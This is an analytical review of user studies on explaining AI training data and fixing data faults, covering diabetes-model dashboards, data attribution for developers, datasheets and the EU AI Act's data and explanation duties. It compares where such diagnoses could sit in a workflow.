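People who used the combined dashboard reported a significantly higher workload and spent longer studying it. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or understanding, whether the researchers tested understanding with questions or asked participants to rate their own. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, an earlier summary by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), reports that the combined dashboard also did best on trust and understanding, but these tests do not support that claim.

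The gain in accuracy is the best evidence so far that people do better with both kinds of explanation, but the study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how many people would have improved the model just by experimenting with the controls. The combined group also had more information than the others, which could explain its gain.

Dropouts may also have affected the result. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not complete the tasks. That left 25 people in the data group, 27 in the model group and 18 in the combined group. If each group started with about 31, the combined group lost about 13 people, while the data group lost about six and the model group about four. The combined dashboard was the most demanding, so the people who struggled most with it may have dropped out, leaving a more capable group.

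Accuracy is also a weak measure of whether the model got better. Suppose small changes to the data moved the accuracy up or down at random, and each retraining had a 40% chance of beating the original score. After three attempts, 78% of participants would have had at least one success to submit. Such luck would help all three groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them unless one group made more attempts, but it makes the 88.8% less impressive. Participants could also raise the score by removing difficult patients, if the limits applied to the test data too. A model trained without anyone over 80 may be unsafe for patients of that age, whatever its accuracy on the rest.

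The dashboards showed faults in the measurements and their distribution, such as outliers and skew, but not wrong labels. For example, a nurse could learn from them that many insulin values were zero, but couldn't learn that someone had recorded a diabetic patient as healthy.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other health workers. Sixteen of them thought explanations of the model alone were not enough. One saw the accuracy rise after an edit but could not tell why from the model dashboard. Another looked at the many zeros and began to suspect "something wrong in the system" rather than in the patients. A data explanation should produce this kind of insight, which resembles the discovery of the missing heart rates in the pneumonia data.

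### Letting users repair the data

The same research group then varied how much control people had over the data. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, all 74 participants saw a combined dashboard. Half edited the data by hand, and 84% of them improved the model's accuracy. The other half could only choose among automatic corrections, and 67% of them improved accuracy. Final accuracy was significantly higher with manual editing, but trust was about the same.

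The researchers attribute the difference to health workers' subject knowledge. This is plausible, but manual editing also offers far more settings, and so more chances of finding one that happens to score well. Some participants lost confidence when their edits made the model worse, and one thought changing medical data directly was too risky. The researchers suggest that colleagues should approve each change and that every change should be reversible.

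A third study, *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025), dealt with skewed data. It measured how well a dataset covers a group by the group's representation rate, which is the size of the group divided by the size of the largest group for the same feature. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild condition, 150 with a moderate one and 250 with a severe one, the rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The study's tool showed health workers these rates and the model's accuracy for each group. The health workers could then have a program generate artificial patient records for the smaller groups, and correct or delete any that made no medical sense.

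Of the 35 participants, 31 improved representation and 24 improved accuracy, by an average of 2.1%. Nobody finished with a less accurate model. Participants also did slightly but significantly better than an automatic search for the best-balanced data. Those who improved the model made more corrections to diagnostic measurements in the artificial records, which suggests that their medical knowledge helped. Generating many artificial patients from only a few real ones tended to produce implausible records.

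Trust in the system rose by about 7% over the session. But every participant used the same tool, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of spending up to 30 minutes repairing the data.

The tool's overall data quality score fell during these repairs, mainly because the columns became more strongly correlated with each other. Participants defended the stronger correlation on medical grounds, because many people with diabetes have both a high body mass index and high blood pressure. They may be right, or the link may be stronger in the artificial patients than in real ones. A single quality score is a poor guide for users if it can fall when the data become more realistic. The score also weights every kind of fault equally, although some faults matter much more than others for a particular decision.

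### Explaining training data to the people affected

Most people who deal with an AI system cannot edit its data and can only decide how far to trust the system. Anik and Bunt designed their explanations for this audience. Each explanation covers how the data were collected, which groups they include, what uses they suit and what problems they have. The 27 participants read these explanations for four imaginary systems. The data for two of the systems had obvious faults, such as small samples and unequal numbers of men and women.

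| | Systems with balanced data | Systems with faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (scale of 6 to 42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness (scale of 4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The figures are medians, and both differences are statistically significant. However, the systems with faulty data were always the ones that recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, while those with balanced data handled university admissions and speaker recognition. People may trust an algorithm less with bail than with identifying a voice, whatever its training data. The study had no group that saw the systems without explanations, so it cannot rule this out.

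The interviews give more direct evidence that people used the content. Twenty-two participants said what they read affected their trust, and several spotted imbalances between groups. The remaining five said the mere existence of an explanation made them trust the system more, so a company could gain their trust by publishing a description of its data even if the data were bad.

In *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), six participants could not judge a system's fairness from its data alone. Three of them, all with machine learning experience, wanted to know which factors went into a decision. This suggests that data and model explanations could complement each other for end users too, but Anik and Bunt leave combining them to future research. They also propose testing data explanations with journalists and with companies deciding whether to buy a system.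 Unlike someone applying for bail, a buyer can refuse a system trained on unsuitable data.

### How developers look at data now

Developers are better placed to act on a data fault, and interviews suggest that they see data as their main problem. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who build or use AI systems in fields such as health care and recruitment. The developers typically used standard models and spent much of their time on the data. They had traced failures to missing values, wrong labels, outdated records and dates that a program had read as ordinary numbers. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution.

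The people who only used such systems had other priorities. One doctor was curious about training data but called looking into it a time-consuming luxury, and thought a back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic" during work. Others wanted help deciding when to trust an answer or how to phrase a question. These findings come from only ten interviews, so they give a rough picture of the two groups' needs.

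A follow-up survey in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) showed 31 developers a mock debugging tool. The tool displayed a misclassified bird or a wrong credit decision, together with the training examples most relevant to the mistake. Participants could choose how many examples to see and significantly favoured ten, the maximum, so some might have wanted more.

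Developers could also choose what "relevant" meant. The tool could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight. No option was a clear favourite, because the choice depended on what each developer suspected. For example, a developer who suspects a label is wrong wants to know what would happen if it changed. Most attribution research measures only the effect of removing a single example, which doesn't suit that developer or the many who want to see a group of examples.

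Even specialists often check data by eye. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who work on data for language models. All ten named data quality as a challenge and inspected data in spreadsheets. Many also wrote their own code, but no specialised tool was in general use. One participant described reading the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle". If 3% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of ten examples will include no wrong labels 74% of the time.

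Some of the developers looked at the training data only after a model had produced surprising outputs. This is a reason to put data checks where developers investigate failures, since many won't open a separate tool before something goes wrong. But developers who check data only after a failure will miss data faults that raise a model's score.

### Three places to put the diagnosis

A developer or user facing a single failure would learn different things from a combined explanation tool, a separate data checker and written documentation.

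The combined dashboard for the diabetes model includes data diagnosis in an explanation tool. Suppose the model classifies a diabetic patient as healthy. The dashboard shows a nurse which measurements matter most to the model overall and how many insulin values are zero. But it does not show whether this patient's record has a zero for insulin, or whether that caused the mistake. Eleven of the 30 health workers interviewed asked for explanations of individual patients.

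Training data attribution could help diagnose an individual mistake, though not always reliably. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) planted wrong labels in training data and traced single mistakes back to the examples that contributed most to them. For one misread handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training examples had wrong labels, but for one misclassified medical scan, only three of the ten did. A developer would probably see the problem at once in the first case, but in the second might spend hours checking seven scans with correct labels.

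Müller and Markert's label checker is a separate data-checking tool. A developer who runs it on the test set gets a list of the items with the most suspicious labels and can see whether the item the model failed on is there. If it is, the label may be wrong rather than the model's answer. The tool doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, and someone still has to check the label, since many flagged labels are correct.

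Data and model tools can also be separate steps in one program. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a user test of a program for people who do not write code. Participants loaded and explored a dataset about customers who leave a company, trained a model, and then opened a dashboard with explanations of the model. The data step counted as successful if the participant opened a window with a sample of the data, so the test does not show whether anyone could have found a fault in the data.

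The best-known format for documenting a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators write down why and how they made it, what it contains and what uses it suits. Datasheets are meant for developers, and Anik and Bunt adapted them for the public. One of their participants imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by an admissions system, and finding that only 1% of the training data came from Indian students. The applicant would then have a reason to question the decision, but the document could not show whether the shortage of Indian students had affected it.

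| Arrangement | Information about a single failure | Main gap | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the explanation tool | How the model works, next to general faults in its data | Whether those faults caused this failure | Developers, or experts with access to the data |
| Separate data checker | Whether the item's label looks suspicious | How the model reached its answer | Developers and auditors |
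| Documentation | Whether the data were suitable for this kind of case | Faults in individual items | Buyers, journalists and people who want to contest a decision |

### Weighing the arrangements

Label checks take less computing when they run separately from the explanation tool. A developer can check the whole dataset once, in advance, and store the result next to each item for the tool to look up. Attribution takes more computing because it has to start again from each failure. Documentation takes hardly any, but someone has to write it and update it when the dataset changes, or it becomes misleading.

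A lack of machine learning expertise is a smaller obstacle than some developers expect. Four of the nine machine learning experts in Anik and Bunt's study thought the explanations would better suit people with backgrounds like theirs. The less experienced participants did not share this concern. Nearly all participants found the explanations easy to understand, though nobody tested whether they had understood them correctly. Judging whether a label is right also takes knowledge of the subject, and a nurse may have more of that than a developer.

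Too much information is a more serious problem, as the workload of the combined dashboard showed. Thirteen of the 30 health workers interviewed thought details of data faults mattered more to medical researchers than to people treating patients. Although Bhattacharya and colleagues have the strongest evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation, they concluded that these details belong in a secondary view, with only a short summary on the first screen.

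Paterakis and colleagues want a language model to select and rephrase explanations for each user. This could reduce the load on users, but the model might also describe faults that do not exist, and a nurse would have no easy way to check.

Privacy also limits what a tool can show. A developer who traces a wrong credit decision to ten training examples may need to read them, but showing them to the rejected applicant would disclose other people's finances. Summaries are safer, though a count for a very small group can still reveal something about its members. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving people the information they need for their role.

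Developers would probably find it most practical to run the checks in a separate tool and show the result for the failed item inside the explanation tool. A developer who opened a failure would then see whether reviewers had confirmed the label before seeing a map of the parts of the input the model had used. The order matters because an explanation of why a model failed is misleading if the model was right. This design would add one line to the screen and need no new science, but none of these studies tested it. People without access to the data cannot act on a diagnosis, so documentation and a way to report a suspected error would be more useful to them.

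### Data quality and explanation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also treats data quality and explanation separately. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
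|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Manage the quality of training, validation and test data, including their labelling, gaps and possible biases |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output, including the system's limits and, where appropriate, information about the data |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain to a person affected by certain decisions what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

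Article 10 comes closest to requiring a data audit. It requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose, but it does not require the provider to show any faults to the person affected. Article 13 gives the deployer some information about the data, much as a datasheet would. Article 86 concerns the individual decision and does not mention training data.

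Under the timetable adopted in 2024, all three articles apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Articles 10 and 13 for these uses until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the date for the right to an explanation in Article 86. Whether a provider has to meet the data requirements in December 2026 therefore depends on whether the postponement is adopted.

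Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because a model gave it a low score, and the model had learned from records that wrongly listed many repaid loans as defaults. The bank could explain truthfully that the applicant's short credit history counted against them. Neither the bank nor the applicant would learn that the records were wrong from this explanation. Only the model's provider could find the fault, and it may never hear about the applicant's complaint unless the bank passes it on.
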